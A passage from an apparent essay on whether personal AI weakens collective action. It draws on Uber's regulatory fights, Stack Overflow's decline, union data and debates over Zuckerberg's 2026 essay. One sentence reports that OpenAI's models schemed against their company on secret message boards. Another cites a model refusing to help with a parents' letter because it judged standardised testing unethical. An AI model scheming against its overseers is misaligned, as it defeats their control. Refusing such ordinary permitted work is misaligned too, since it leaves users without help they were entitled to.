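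In August 2018 the New York City Council voted by 39 to 6 to stop issuing most new licences for for-hire cars for a year. Uber had many more riders than in 2015 and had again asked them to object, warning of higher prices and longer waits. So having more dependent customers did not give the company more power.

By then, the number of for-hire cars had risen from about 63,000 to more than 100,000, so congestion was harder to dismiss and riders had less reason to fear a freeze. Uber had also lost much of its goodwill. In January 2017, taxi drivers stopped serving Kennedy Airport for an hour to protest President Trump's travel ban, and many people thought Uber was trying to profit from the stoppage. Hundreds of thousands stopped using the app within days. Reports of sexual harassment at the company came a few weeks later.

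Drivers had also become better organised. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which taxi drivers had founded in 1998, began recruiting Uber drivers too. In 2016, Uber and the Machinists union set up the Independent Drivers Guild. The Guild could not negotiate a contract, and critics called it a company union because Uber helped to fund it, but it campaigned for tips and minimum pay. After six drivers died by suicide within several months, the Alliance held vigils and told the council about their debts and falling incomes. A study for the city's taxi regulator then found that 85% of app drivers earned less than a proposed minimum of $17.22 an hour after expenses. The council passed a law on minimum pay along with the cap.

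In 2015 the dispute was mainly about traffic, and Uber presented itself as defending riders against the taxi industry. By 2018 it was also about whether drivers, many of them working for Uber, could make a living. The drivers' groups gave councillors a reason to vote for the cap and some protection from angry riders. They also had a strong interest in the cap, because it protected existing drivers from new competitors. But the drivers' campaign, Uber's scandals and the growth in traffic all happened at the same time, so nobody can say whether the cap would have passed without the drivers.

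### Proposition 22

Organised drivers were less successful in California. In 2019 unions persuaded the state legislature to pass AB5, a law that would have made most app drivers employees, with a minimum wage and sick pay. Uber, Lyft and several delivery companies put Proposition 22 on the November 2020 ballot to keep drivers as contractors. It promised them 120% of the minimum wage for time spent on trips and deliveries, but not for time spent waiting. The companies spent about $200 million, roughly ten times as much as their opponents. They also sent messages to riders and drivers through their apps, and when a court ordered them to comply with AB5, they threatened to suspend service. About 59% of voters approved the measure.

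This fits the theory of platform power, since the companies lost in the legislature and won by appealing to the public. But the result doesn't show how much of their support came from loyalty and how much from advertising. Some voters may have believed the companies' claim that drivers wanted to remain contractors, which was true of some drivers.

In California, the drivers' opponents could make a stronger threat to voters than Uber could in New York. New York's 2018 cap left every existing car on the road, while Californians heard that their rides might disappear. The unions also had to persuade millions of voters, rather than a few dozen New York councillors who would listen to organised groups. Culpepper and Thelen think courts and competition authorities are the most likely to check platforms in the long run, because they are less exposed to pressure from consumers. In 2022 the highest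 court in Massachusetts removed a measure similar to California's from the ballot.

### What this predicts for AI companies

On this theory, AI companies should be able to rally users against laws that would make their assistants visibly worse, such as limits on legal advice or emotional conversations. They should find it much harder to rally users against rules on safety testing or accident reporting, which most people would never notice. The pharmacy technician, for example, might oppose a law that stopped her chatbot from explaining her contract but support one that limited how her hospital uses AI to monitor staff.

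People may defend an assistant more strongly than a taxi app. A freelancer who earns her living with AI agents would lose income if a law restricted them, and someone who talks to an AI companion every night might feel that the government was taking away a friend. Users have already campaigned against companies withdrawing particular AI models. Companies can also show a political message to users who are asking for advice in a conversation that nobody else sees.

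Platform power should nevertheless be weaker when a regulator penalises a single firm, since its users can switch to another assistant. It could also collapse if a company leaked intimate conversations or used them to sell things, since users would then have a grievance against the company. Opponents could also change what people think the issue is about, as happened in Denmark and New York. They might talk about jobs or electricity bills, for example. Changing the issue usually takes an organisation with money and credibility, and personal AI may make such organisations harder to sustain.

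An experiment could test the prediction by describing the same AI law to regular AI users and to similar people who rarely use AI, then telling a random half of each group that the law would make assistants less helpful. If this warning reduced support no more among regular users than among the others, dependence on AI would not be giving companies the kind of power that Culpepper and Thelen describe. The prediction would also fail if companies used their apps to ask users to oppose a law that clearly threatened the service, and few users responded.

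## The argument about personal AI and its critics, 2025 to 2026

The argument that personal AI weakens collective action draws on several writers, who mostly defend different parts of it. They ask what happens when governments, companies and individuals come to need people less. None of them tries to show what Olson had argued sixty years earlier, that groups survive by meeting their members' private needs. Critics reply that the danger is exaggerated, or that capable individuals and angry workers will provide checks of their own.

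### Institutions that can do without people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments have served people tolerably well mainly because they could not run without them. People influence these systems on purpose when they vote, strike or boycott. They also influence them without trying, because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and workers have received about 60% of GDP for more than a century. If AI did most of the work, people would lose much of their spending power, and a strike would cost an employer little.

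Kulveit and his colleagues compare the result to a state funded by oil. Its government can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and has less reason to listen to citizens because it doesn't need their taxes. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies might behave the same way. It could share the money with citizens, but they would then depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

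This supports the last two of the five claims, that checks on AI will weaken and that its governance will suffer. The cause, however, is the replacement of workers, which would weaken a union even if every worker belonged to it. Kulveit and colleagues do expect AI companions to replace human advisers, therapists and partners, but they treat this mainly as a loss of human influence over culture.

Timing connects the two arguments. Hospitals still need pharmacy technicians, so technicians who organise now can win lasting rules on how their employers use AI. A ten-year delay in organising caused by chatbots would matter a great deal if automation weakened their bargaining power in the meantime, but less if automation were slow, because they could still win those rules later.

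Kulveit and his colleagues propose, among other remedies, AI delegates that would represent each person's interests and keep pace with institutions that AI increasingly runs. But companies would have agents too, and could coordinate them more easily. A landlord can give a thousand agents one goal and the same files, whereas a thousand tenants' agents would each serve someone with a different rent and a different fear of eviction. The tenants' agents would therefore face the free-rider problem before they could act together.

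Agents might still handle this problem better than people do. They could compare complaints overnight and promise that their users will withhold rent only if 600 others do the same, so no one would have to go first. The landlord's agents could respond with a discount for the first hundred tenants who settle. Which side would gain more is still largely guesswork.

### People who can do without one another

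The philosopher Dan Williams is more concerned with individuals. In *Superintelligence and the Decline of Human Interdependence*, he argues that AI's most significant effects will come from tools that serve people "too well", rather than from AI agents that threaten human survival. He expects people to rely on one another less because machines will meet their needs better. Williams wrote this as a short speech for a general audience and called it speculative. His argument is a bold version of the claim that personal AI meets people's needs one at a time, but people may still organise as much as before even if they need each other less.

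In *AI Individualism* (2025), Brandtzaeg, Marita Skjuve and Asbjørn Følstad predict that people will turn to AI for information, practical help and emotional support that they used to get from others. The social ties most at risk are weak ones, which matter for organising because a campaign often reaches a new workplace through somebody's acquaintance there. They offered the idea as a framework for research and said only that AI may partly replace such ties.

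By August 2026, Brandtzaeg was also writing about "AI capital", meaning resources that privately owned systems supply on demand. He contrasts it with social capital, which people build up by helping one another. If the technician gets advice about radiography from a friend of a friend, she owes a small favour and gains a contact who might later ask her to sign a petition. If she gets the same advice from a chatbot, she may pay a subscription fee, but she owes no favour and gains no contact who might later ask for her support.

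AI capital should help most where social capital is scarce. A student whose family knows no radiographers may get good advice about that career for the first time, and Brandtzaeg accepts that an assistant can be a lifeline for isolated people. Someone can also have plenty of both AI capital and social capital. Whether social capital declines therefore depends on how many people stop exchanging favours once they have an assistant.

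The law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2026) make much stronger claims in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, first posted in December 2025. They call AI systems "a death sentence" for civic institutions. By an institution they mean the shared norms and roles that guide an activity, such as journalism, rather than an organisation, such as a newspaper. They argue that AI erodes expertise, removes the points at which people argue over a decision, and isolates people from one another.

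Hartzog and Silbey's argument about isolation starts from what Putnam called generalised reciprocity, in which people help others without expecting anything back from them, trusting that somebody else will help them later. An AI system can't take part in this exchange. They also think that flattery from chatbots makes users worse at handling disagreement. They cite a study of "workslop", AI output that creates extra work for whoever receives it, in which 42% of recipients came to see the colleague who sent it as less trustworthy.

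They also distinguish expressing grievances from building the coalitions that resolve them. AI can help a thousand people write their own complaints, but somebody still has to persuade them to agree on a demand and drop the less important complaints. For this reason, AI could plausibly increase the number of letters to legislators while weakening the organisations behind them.

Hartzog and Silbey argue that personal AI replaces human help, which weakens social ties and civic skills and, in turn, democratic checks. They base this argument mainly on how AI systems work and on older sociology, and some of their inferences are hasty. For example, they write that every minute people spend seeking comfort from a machine displaces time they could be spending with other people. But someone who talks to a chatbot at midnight may have given up television rather than a phone call to a friend.

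### Compared with what?

Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied to Hartzog and Silbey in January 2026. According to the abstract in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he thinks they compare AI with ideal institutions, when real courts, universities and newspapers fall well short. Somebody who can't afford a lawyer must choose between a chatbot's imperfect help and no help. Perlman wants people to judge each use of AI separately, by its drawbacks and benefits. The legal scholar Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for Jotwell, points out that Perlman's school is enthusiastic about AI and that Claude helped to draft the reply, though neither fact makes the argument wrong.

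Perlman's question is worth asking about unions. About nine in ten American employees don't belong to one, so a chatbot that explains an overtime clause usually replaces a web search, a guess or a call to a relative rather than a conversation with a union representative. But organisers hope to recruit these workers, and a confusing contract can give them a reason to talk to an organiser. The right comparison is therefore with what would have happened in the same workplace without AI, including any group that would have formed there later.

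Horwitz adds that commitment to institutions was fading long before chatbots. He gives the example of *New York Times* reporters who protested in 2020 against the editor of the opinion pages, a separate part of the paper, until the publisher gave way. He compares AI to an accelerant poured on a house already on fire. If he is right, falling membership alone is weak evidence of AI's effect, and researchers should look for a change in how fast it falls.

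The R Street Institute, a free-market American think tank, published a more optimistic essay. It describes Americans as a nation of joiners who kept founding new associations through wars, mass immigration and industrial change. In the nineteenth century they built a network of lyceums, local societies that held lectures and debates. The essay's modern examples include a running club that raises money for local causes, a group for Jewish parents at an Episcopal school, and a weekly meeting where older women hear talks about other people's work.

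These examples show that people still enjoy meeting, and that some groups offer things an assistant can't. They don't show how many groups there are, because anyone who looks for flourishing clubs will find some even during a decline. The essay accepts that suburban sprawl, long commutes and mass media reduced civic engagement in the twentieth century. Americans could still like joining groups but end up with far fewer organisations that can bargain with an employer.

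### Whether needing people creates solidarity

Williams, Brandtzaeg, and Hartzog and Silbey all see value in people's dependence on one another. But dependence does not obviously produce solidarity, a willingness to make some sacrifice for other people in the same position. It may only bring people into contact, and sometimes it may not do even that.

The history of insurance gives little support to the stronger claim. Members of the Conway lodge relied on it for sick pay but mostly stayed away from its meetings, and many Swedish workers left their unions' unemployment funds when fees rose. Dependence can also make people obedient, as when a tenant keeps quiet because she needs her landlord's goodwill.

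Contact can matter even if it produces no solidarity. Suppose the pharmacy technician has ten colleagues, and two of them have had the same trouble with the supervisor. If she tells five colleagues at random what happened, there is a 78% chance that at least one of those two hears about it. If she tells only two colleagues, the chance falls to 38%, and if she tells only a chatbot, it is zero. This works even if she feels no loyalty to her colleagues and tells them only because she needs someone to talk to.

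Personal AI may do most of its damage to collective action early, before people know that they share a complaint. That damage would be easier to repair than a general loss of solidarity, because an assistant could offer to put its user in touch with others who have the same problem, as some designers now propose.

People still have reasons to act together even when they can get advice and company from AI. The R Street essay mentions residents of Washington, DC, who work together to get rid of mosquitoes. Mosquitoes fly from one garden to the next, so no household can solve the problem alone, however good its AI assistant is. Monitoring software at work is often similar, because a nurse can rarely get her ward exempted on her own. Personal AI doesn't remove this dependence on others, and may even make it more visible if it tells a worker that only a collective agreement could change a rule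 she dislikes.

### Billions of agents as a balance of power

Mark Zuckerberg set out the most ambitious defence of personal AI in August 2026, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong. If everyone had one, he says, courts would be fairer than they are today, when one side often has far more money and skill. He makes the same argument about cybersecurity and business. In each case, he thinks the danger comes from unequal access and the remedy is to give everyone superintelligence.

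Zuckerberg also rejects a single benevolent superintelligence because people's values conflict, so any such system would have to favour some people over others. He wants each agent to pursue its user's goals, within legal and safety limits. As a counterexample, he cites a model that refused to help with a letter to parents on the grounds that standardised testing was unethical. Meta plans to offer free agents to billions of people, with a private mode that the company cannot read.

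He accepts that personal AI will meet many individual needs, but he does not think this will weaken checks on power, because he expects capable individuals to restrain companies and governments themselves. His view has some merit, since a tenant with a good legal assistant is harder to cheat, and a private assistant would let a worker ask about her right to organise without her employer finding out.

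Suppose a company overcharges 10,000 customers by $40 each. With $400,000 at stake, the company could sensibly spend a large part of that on its defence, while no customer would spend more than $40. If AI assistants can file claims for $1 each, the company may face 10,000 claims and have to pay. Personal AI is a good check on the company in this case because every customer who claims gets her own money back.

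Now suppose the customers want a law to stop companies overcharging in future. Each would benefit from the law whether or not she helped to pass it. An assistant that served only her private interests might therefore advise her to free-ride and leave the work to others. It would give different advice if she cared about other customers and told it so. Aligning an assistant with its user doesn't solve the collective action problem, because the assistant's advice depends on how willing the user already is to contribute.

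Equal access to an agent also doesn't mean equal access to computing power. Meta would offer a free version and auction additional computing power to people who want it. Zuckerberg says the auction would give everyone the lowest possible price. Brandtzaeg replies that auctions distribute resources by ability to pay, not need. In the overcharging case, the company could buy much more computing power than any of its customers could. This would matter little for a simple refund but a lot in a long, complicated lawsuit, where an agent with more computing power can keep producing new arguments.

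Brandtzaeg agrees with Zuckerberg that no single superintelligence should be in control, but objects that the few companies that own the infrastructure would still decide what everyone's agents cost and how they behave. He also cites a New Mexico judge who had just ordered Meta to pay $567 million to address harms from its products, on top of a $375 million penalty after a jury found that Meta had misled users about safety and enabled the sexual exploitation of young people. For Brandtzaeg, the case shows that people need public oversight even when they have access to a company's products. It also shows that courts can restrain a powerful company without a mass movement.

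Open models, which anyone can download and modify, partly answer the objection about infrastructure. Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that on the day the essay came out, Meta announced an open model that runs on a personal computer. A company would find it hard to change or withdraw a model that people already run at home. But the most capable models need far more computing power than a home can supply. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, told Chan and Ortutay that Zuckerberg was right that open models are important, but that only Meta would benefit if everyone used systems Meta had designed.

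Other critics thought Zuckerberg was focused on the wrong danger. Platformer objected that he treats AI safety as a matter of who has power, when companies may be unable to control the systems at all. It cited recent revelations that OpenAI's models had schemed against the company on secret message boards. If users can't rely on agents to serve them, handing out more agents does not create the balance Zuckerberg describes.

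In his own essay, he makes two exceptions to the principle that wide distribution keeps people safe. To prevent cyberattacks and bioterrorism, he wants the police, the military and others who defend society to always have more power and resources than those who threaten it. He also wants AI companies to give the government early versions of their models. These proposals rely on a strong state, which citizens would then need some way to restrain.

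The other exception concerns AI that improves itself. Zuckerberg says such a system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence out of the same computing power. If it ran on 5% of the world's computing power while the other 95% became no more efficient, it would have more than five times the effective capacity of everyone else combined. In response, he says Meta and other companies should devote the significant majority of their computing power to people's own goals. But users could not hold the companies to this through agents that run on the companies' computers. Meta is giving its independent directors authority over safety criteria for new models, though Zuckerberg still controls the company.

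The balance of power he describes therefore depends on company promises and government action, and someone has to hold both companies and governments to account. Unions, campaign groups and political parties have done this in the past. Personal AI could make this work easier, but Zuckerberg does not explain how people who each pursue their own goals would come to do it together.

*Zuckerberg's vision for an AI assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports an objection from the sociologist Sherry Turkle. Zuckerberg had described an agent that plans recipes for him and his daughter to bake together at weekends, and Turkle asked what it was doing that a loving father couldn't do or wouldn't want to do. Associations face a similar choice about what to delegate, because planning a church supper is a chore for some members but the reason others come.

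### Whether people would organise against AI

These forecasts could all be wrong if AI provokes people into organising. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and his colleagues, among others, for describing a society that slides toward disaster with little opposition. He says they include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. People who feel threatened by a technology often strike, protest or demand new laws, and their opponents organise in response.

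His historical examples are the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, when farm labourers destroyed threshing machines. He also points to the Writers Guild of America, whose film and television writers demanded protection from AI in their 2023 strike. He thinks AI may threaten many skilled professionals, who should be better placed to organise than earlier victims of automation.

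Jedlička argues that beliefs about AI can matter as much as its actual effects. Workers who blame AI for layoffs may organise against it even if bad management was the real cause, just as depositors can ruin a sound bank by believing it is about to fail. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society caused by people's expectations of advanced AI, possibly before the technology arrives. Granovetter's threshold model helps explain such a break, because in it many people can join in at once after a long period in which almost nobody acted.

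This is a useful correction, but it is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice the danger and coordinate to stop it. They doubt it because companies that profit from AI could use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Jedlička's examples are also inconclusive. He concedes that the Luddites and the Swing rioters often had only a short-lived direct impact, and that today's protests are too small to stop the spread of AI. The screenwriters had a strong union long before anybody worried about chatbots, so their strike shows what an existing organisation can do, but not how easily people can form a new one.

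Jedlička also expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to form an opposing bloc of "AI-loyalists". He mainly means the employees of AI companies and the firms that serve them, but freelancers who rely on personal agents could side with them, much as Uber riders defended the company against regulation.

His criticism therefore applies better to AI that replaces workers than to AI that helps them. Layoffs and new data centres give people a visible loss and a company to blame. A person who gradually asks her colleagues for less advice has no such grievance, and may be pleased with the change.

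## AI at work, online help communities and unions, 2022 to 2026

Programmers were among the first who could get good help from AI instead of from one another. For years they had relied on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer strangers' questions for free. Each answer stays public, which makes it a collective good. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, programmers could ask it the same kinds of questions in private and get replies in seconds.

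### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

Within six months of ChatGPT's release, weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell from about 60,000 to 40,000. Weekly posts had already been falling by about 7,000 a year, so *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared the site with four similar ones that ChatGPT should have affected less. Two were programming sites for Russian and Chinese speakers, many of whom could not easily get ChatGPT. The other two covered university and research mathematics, which ChatGPT was then bad at. Relative to these sites, Stack Overflow's posts fell by an average of 15% over the six months, and the gap reached 25% by the end. Newcomers and experts cut back by similar amounts, and votes on the remaining posts barely changed, so the site was not simply losing its worst posts.

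*The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) estimated that the site also lost about a million visitors a day, or 12%. In their data, people with newer accounts were the most likely to stop asking questions. The two studies may differ on this because del Rio-Chanona and her colleagues measured experience by the number of earlier posts and counted answers as well as questions. A loss of newcomers would matter more in the long run, since some people who ask questions presumably go on to answer them.

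The fall then accelerated. Figures in PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, imply that new questions dropped by 41% in 2023, 49% in 2024 and 73% in 2025. In July 2026 programmers asked 1,442 questions, compared with 207,204 in March 2014, the site's busiest month. Poleg, in *Questions Humans Still Ask*, cautions that AI cannot explain all of this, because the decline began long before ChatGPT and because the site's volunteer moderators went on strike in 2023. But programmers asked only 109,000 questions in 2025, and they would have asked about 800,000 if the number had kept falling at its 2020 to 2022 rate.

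The number of easy questions fell fastest. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sorted 54,600 questions about Python programming by difficulty. In the three years after ChatGPT's release, basic questions fell from about a third of the total to 7%, while advanced ones grew from about 15% to 54%. But the total was shrinking rapidly, and if the rest of the site followed the same pattern, the number of advanced questions also fell, from roughly 200,000 in 2022 to under 60,000 in 2025.

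A union whose members behaved the same way would first stop hearing routine questions about overtime or holiday pay. Its representatives would have more time for serious disputes but would meet fewer new employees, who tend to ask those questions.

### Whether company protects a group

Burtch and his colleagues also counted posts in Reddit's programming communities and found no sign of a decline. They attributed the difference from Stack Overflow to "social fabric". People mostly exchange information on Stack Overflow, while Reddit's programmers also chat, joke and get to know one another, and a chatbot is a poorer substitute for that. If this is right, a union branch or professional association could survive losing its advice service as long as members enjoyed one another's company.

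The explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it directly. Reddit and Stack Overflow differ in many ways besides sociability, and the data end less than four months after ChatGPT's release.

A better test would compare sociable and purely practical communities on the same site. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) did something close to this in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*. They followed 26 Reddit communities where people want facts or procedures, such as legal advice and technical support, and 29 where people want sympathy or shared experience, such as grief and relationships. They compared both kinds with 90 hobby communities, such as knitting and houseplants, where a chatbot has less to offer.

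Posts in the practical communities rose by 5% relative to the hobby communities between the winter and spring before ChatGPT's release and the same months a year later. If the social fabric explanation were right, the practical communities should have shrunk. The true change could have been zero, but the results rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. By 2024 and 2025 posts were up 24%, but Google had by then signed a licensing deal with Reddit and changed how its search results summarise answers, so this later rise is weak evidence about the effect of chatbots.

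The grief and relationship communities did no better than the practical ones. Before ChatGPT's release they had grown by an average of about 11% a year relative to the hobby communities, and in the months after it they did not grow. Because the earlier growth had varied so much from year to year, Ibrahim and Zaki drew no conclusion about which kind of community AI affected more. For the same reason, the lack of growth is only weak evidence that people had begun confiding in chatbots.

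Caution was justified because the same comparison, run at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, often produced apparent effects as large as those in published studies. For example, posts in communities for idle curiosity, where people ask for simple explanations or the name of a half-remembered film, fell by 18% after ChatGPT's release, but they had already been falling by 18% a year for at least five years.

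Posts written by AI could have hidden a fall in human ones. Ibrahim and Zaki used detection software to estimate that the share of posts written by AI grew by two to three percentage points more in the practical communities than in the hobby ones. Hiding even an 8% fall in human posts would have taken a difference of about five points, which is just within the margin of error in some versions of the estimate. They are less certain about who writes the replies, because their software missed most replies from newer models.

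Practical communities can keep their members without offering much company, so something else must explain why Stack Overflow collapsed. A programmer can test a chatbot's answer immediately by running the code, but a tenant asking about her lease has no such test and may want to hear from several people who have been in her position. Stack Overflow was also unfriendly to beginners. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new users, which found that 49% were closed, ignored or voted down without explanation. People may leave a group quickly when they already dislike it and can easily check that the replacement works.

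Advice from a union is more like the advice about a lease. The pharmacy technician can test a chatbot's reading of her overtime clause only by risking an argument with her employer. That gives her some reason to check with a person, though less as chatbots become more reliable.

### Questions that used to go to colleagues

Unlike strangers on Reddit, colleagues can join a petition or a strike as well as answer questions. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers, and interviewed 53 of them, about their use of its model Claude. Many now went to Claude first with questions they would once have asked a colleague. One said that Claude had reduced their dependence on their team by 80%, but that the remaining 20% was crucial. A senior engineer was sad that junior staff came with questions less often, but acknowledged that the junior staff got better answers and learned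 faster.

About half said that collaboration in their team had not changed. This can be consistent with the other answers, because people ask more questions when asking is easy. One employee sent 80% to 90% of questions to Claude but was asking "way more" of them. If someone used to take every question to colleagues, and now asks five times as many but sends 80% of them to Claude, they still take the same number to colleagues.

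Anthropic's staff are unusual workers because they build the product. They also answered their employer's survey without anonymity, and those with strong views about Claude were probably more likely to respond. The study is useful mainly for showing which conversations disappear first where AI use is heaviest. Conversations between senior and junior staff matter for organising because many people, in Norway for example, join a union after a colleague or representative recruits them.

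Hadley and Wright's survey of American knowledge workers covers more ordinary workplaces, but only regular users of AI. Half used AI for friendship and enjoyment, and 35% for emotional support, according to Canadian HR Reporter. Only 12% said it made them feel less lonely, and 52% were still moderately or highly lonely at work. Hadley said the data did not show that AI made people lonelier in general. The survey had no comparison group of non-users, so it could not settle that question, and the deactivation experiment is better evidence.

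Lonely employees in the survey were also more likely to fear that AI would worsen or replace their jobs. If the same is true outside the survey, some of the workers with the most reason to want a union know few colleagues they could start one with.

### One person with AI against a team of two

Employers may also reduce contact between colleagues by putting fewer people on a job. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, spent a day devising new products for their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, and with or without AI. Each pair had one person from research and one from the commercial side. Experts who did not know how the participants had worked then scored the proposals.

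| Working arrangement | Gain in quality over working alone without AI | Gain in positive emotions |
|---|---|---|
| Pair without AI | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| One person with AI | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Pair with AI | 0.39 | 0.64 |

The gains are in standard deviations. If quality follows a bell curve, a gain of 0.24 would lift an average proposal above about 59% of those by people working alone without AI, and a gain of 0.37 would lift it above about 64%. One person with AI did at least as well as a pair without it, and adding a colleague hardly improved the result for someone who already had AI.

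AI also provided some of the benefits of working with a colleague. Among people working alone without AI, researchers proposed technical ideas and commercial staff proposed commercial ones, but among those using AI, the two groups' ideas were about equally technical. People working alone with AI finished the day more enthusiastic and less anxious or frustrated than those working alone without it. However, pairs without AI picked the best of their own five ideas about half the time, compared with about 37% for people using AI.

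Dell'Acqua and his colleagues measured a single day's work, and being in a good mood at the end of it is very different from knowing a colleague well enough to ask her to sign a union card. But a manager who read these results might reasonably give the next project to one person instead of two. The chemist and the marketer would then never meet, even if both would have preferred a partner. Workers could lose contact with colleagues through a manager's decision, whereas the usual argument about personal AI covers only people who choose a chatbot over a colleague.

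### American union membership and the AFL-CIO poll

Most of the decline in American union density came before personal AI. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, density fell from 20.1% in 1983 to 10.1% in 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and was still about 10% in 2025. These national figures show no sudden effect of personal AI, but they would not reveal a small effect or one confined to people in their first jobs. Finland's unions, for example, kept most of their density for years while young workers stopped joining.

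Most of the heaviest users of AI did not belong to a union, so programmers could abandon Stack Overflow almost completely without any change in union membership figures. The New Republic notes that the first certified bargaining union at a major American technology company dates only from 2022, at the games maker Activision Blizzard.

Workers seem to want what unions offer on AI. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, polled working people in 2026. Its *New Polling* reports that more than 90% of them favoured protecting jobs and privacy from AI, and that they trusted unions to deliver this more than either political party or employers. Only 7% of those in work said their employer had told them how or when AI monitors them, while 94% said workers should know.

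The federation has a stake in these results, and its announcement does not mention asking people whether they would accept lower pay or slower growth in return for the protections. People can also agree with a union in a poll without joining it or paying dues. Olson's theory predicts this combination of wide support for a collective good and low membership in the organisations that pursue it.

Unions already provide some protection that no chatbot can. In a YouGov survey of 1,634 union members in early 2025, 38% said their contract had at least one rule on automated management or surveillance, such as a requirement that employers tell workers about new tracking tools. But more than 40% did not know whether their contract had any such rules, according to Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026). Personal AI could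 help unions here, because a member who pastes her contract into a chatbot may learn that her union won her the right to dispute a decision made by software.

### Lost leverage and lost need

If union membership falls over the next few years, it may be both because workers have less leverage, since AI can replace them, and because they need the union's help less. Knowing how much leverage affects people's willingness to join would help separate the two causes.

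Being able to find another job easily could make a worker either more or less likely to organise. She has less to fear from being fired for organising, but she can also just leave, as Hirschman's theory of exit and voice suggests. Pezold, Jäger and Nüß (2023), in *Labor Market Tightness and Union Activity*, tested this with more than 5,000 American private-sector workers. They asked the workers how likely they would be to find a new job within three months of being laid off, then told a randomly chosen group the actual chances for people of the same age, education, occupation and region.

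A ten-point rise in workers' estimate of their chances made them one percentage point more likely to say they would vote for a union. Ten points is roughly the difference between the bottom and the top of a business cycle. The information had no effect on people's willingness to write union-related messages or pay for information about unionising. Pezold and her colleagues also found no consistent effect of job shortages or labour shortages on union membership, union elections or strikes in several decades of data from American states and counties.

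If AI cut workers' chances of finding a new job by 30 points, the same ratio would imply that support for unions fell by only about three points. This is a rough estimate, because a permanent loss of jobs might frighten people more than a recession does. It suggests that lost leverage will mainly reduce what unions can win, because a strike by workers whom software can replace does little harm to their employer, even if they all join. If people who still have their jobs became much less willing to join unions, that would need another explanation, and one possibility is that they need unions less.

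The experiment's results also suggest that if a chatbot told a worker she could easily move to a better job, she would be slightly more likely to support a strike, not less.

Pezold and her colleagues found that workers' decisions about unionising depended much more heavily on what their coworkers thought. Personal AI could therefore affect unions without changing anyone's opinion of them, if it led workers to talk to one another less and so underestimate how many of their coworkers would vote yes.

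### Unions that gain from AI

More union members would not automatically mean more opposition to AI companies. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*, points out that the most visible opposition has come from people living near planned data centres. Some of the most powerful unions support the data centres because their members build them.

Construction work is well paid but irregular, and data centres have recently supplied much of it. Without them, private spending on non-residential construction in June 2026 would have been almost 8% lower than a year earlier. A local branch of the electricians' union in Northern Virginia has taken on hundreds of apprentices. North America's Building Trades Unions, a coalition of 14 construction unions, announced a training partnership with OpenAI in March 2026 and a labour agreement for a large data centre in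 Michigan in April. Construction unions have since lobbied against moratoriums on new data centres.

Members of the American Federation of Teachers don't build data centres, but the union too works with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, to train teachers to use AI. Its president opposes a national moratorium, while the president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union has called on all unions to oppose data centres because of the technology they make possible. The leaders of the AFL-CIO, which has to speak for unions on both sides, have avoided joining the local protests.

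Each union is representing its members. An electrician gets a year's wages from building a data centre, while any harm from the finished models is spread over millions of people, most of whom are not in her union. Olson would expect the union to fight for the wages. A union that supports construction can still demand limits on surveillance at work, but this support makes unions a less reliable check on how many powerful models companies build.

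Personal AI could shift this balance further toward the industry. Office workers use chatbots heavily, and advice is much of what their unions can offer. Construction unions offer apprenticeships and access to jobs, which are much harder to replace. If chatbots replaced union advice and weakened the office unions first, the unions that gain from AI would have a larger say in the labour movement, even if total membership hardly changed. Nobody has yet shown that this is happening.

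### Evidence that would link personal AI to union membership

None of these studies links workers' own use of AI to leaving a union or refusing to join one. They show that people ask one another for less help in some settings and that unions have lost members for other reasons, but the connection between the two is still an inference.

An ordinary survey is unlikely to show whether AI assistants reduce union membership. If researchers randomly gave half of a group of American workers a good AI assistant, and this reduced the share in unions from 10% to 9%, they would need about 13,500 workers in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. The surveys of AI use at work cover one or two thousand people.

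New employees in workplaces that already have a union would be much better subjects, because many of them decide whether to join within months. If half of them normally join, researchers could detect a fall to 45% with about 1,600 people in each group. Researchers should also record whom the new employees asked about pay or a difficult manager, and whether anybody invited them to join. If those with the assistant asked colleagues less and received fewer invitations, that would explain a fall in membership. If they used it to find breaches of their contract and reported these to the union, membership might rise.

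Unions could look in their own records for signs that members are using personal AI instead of union services. They know who calls their advice lines, who files grievances and who resigns, and they could ask members who resign what help they now use. If personal AI is replacing the services that make membership worthwhile, Olson's theory predicts that resignations should rise first among members who mostly used the union for advice, and where workers can stop paying and keep their jobs. American public employees have not had to pay a union anything since a 2018 Supreme Court ruling, while in about half the states a private employer and a union can still agree that every worker must pay fees.

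## Experiments on AI use and human contact, 2024 to 2026

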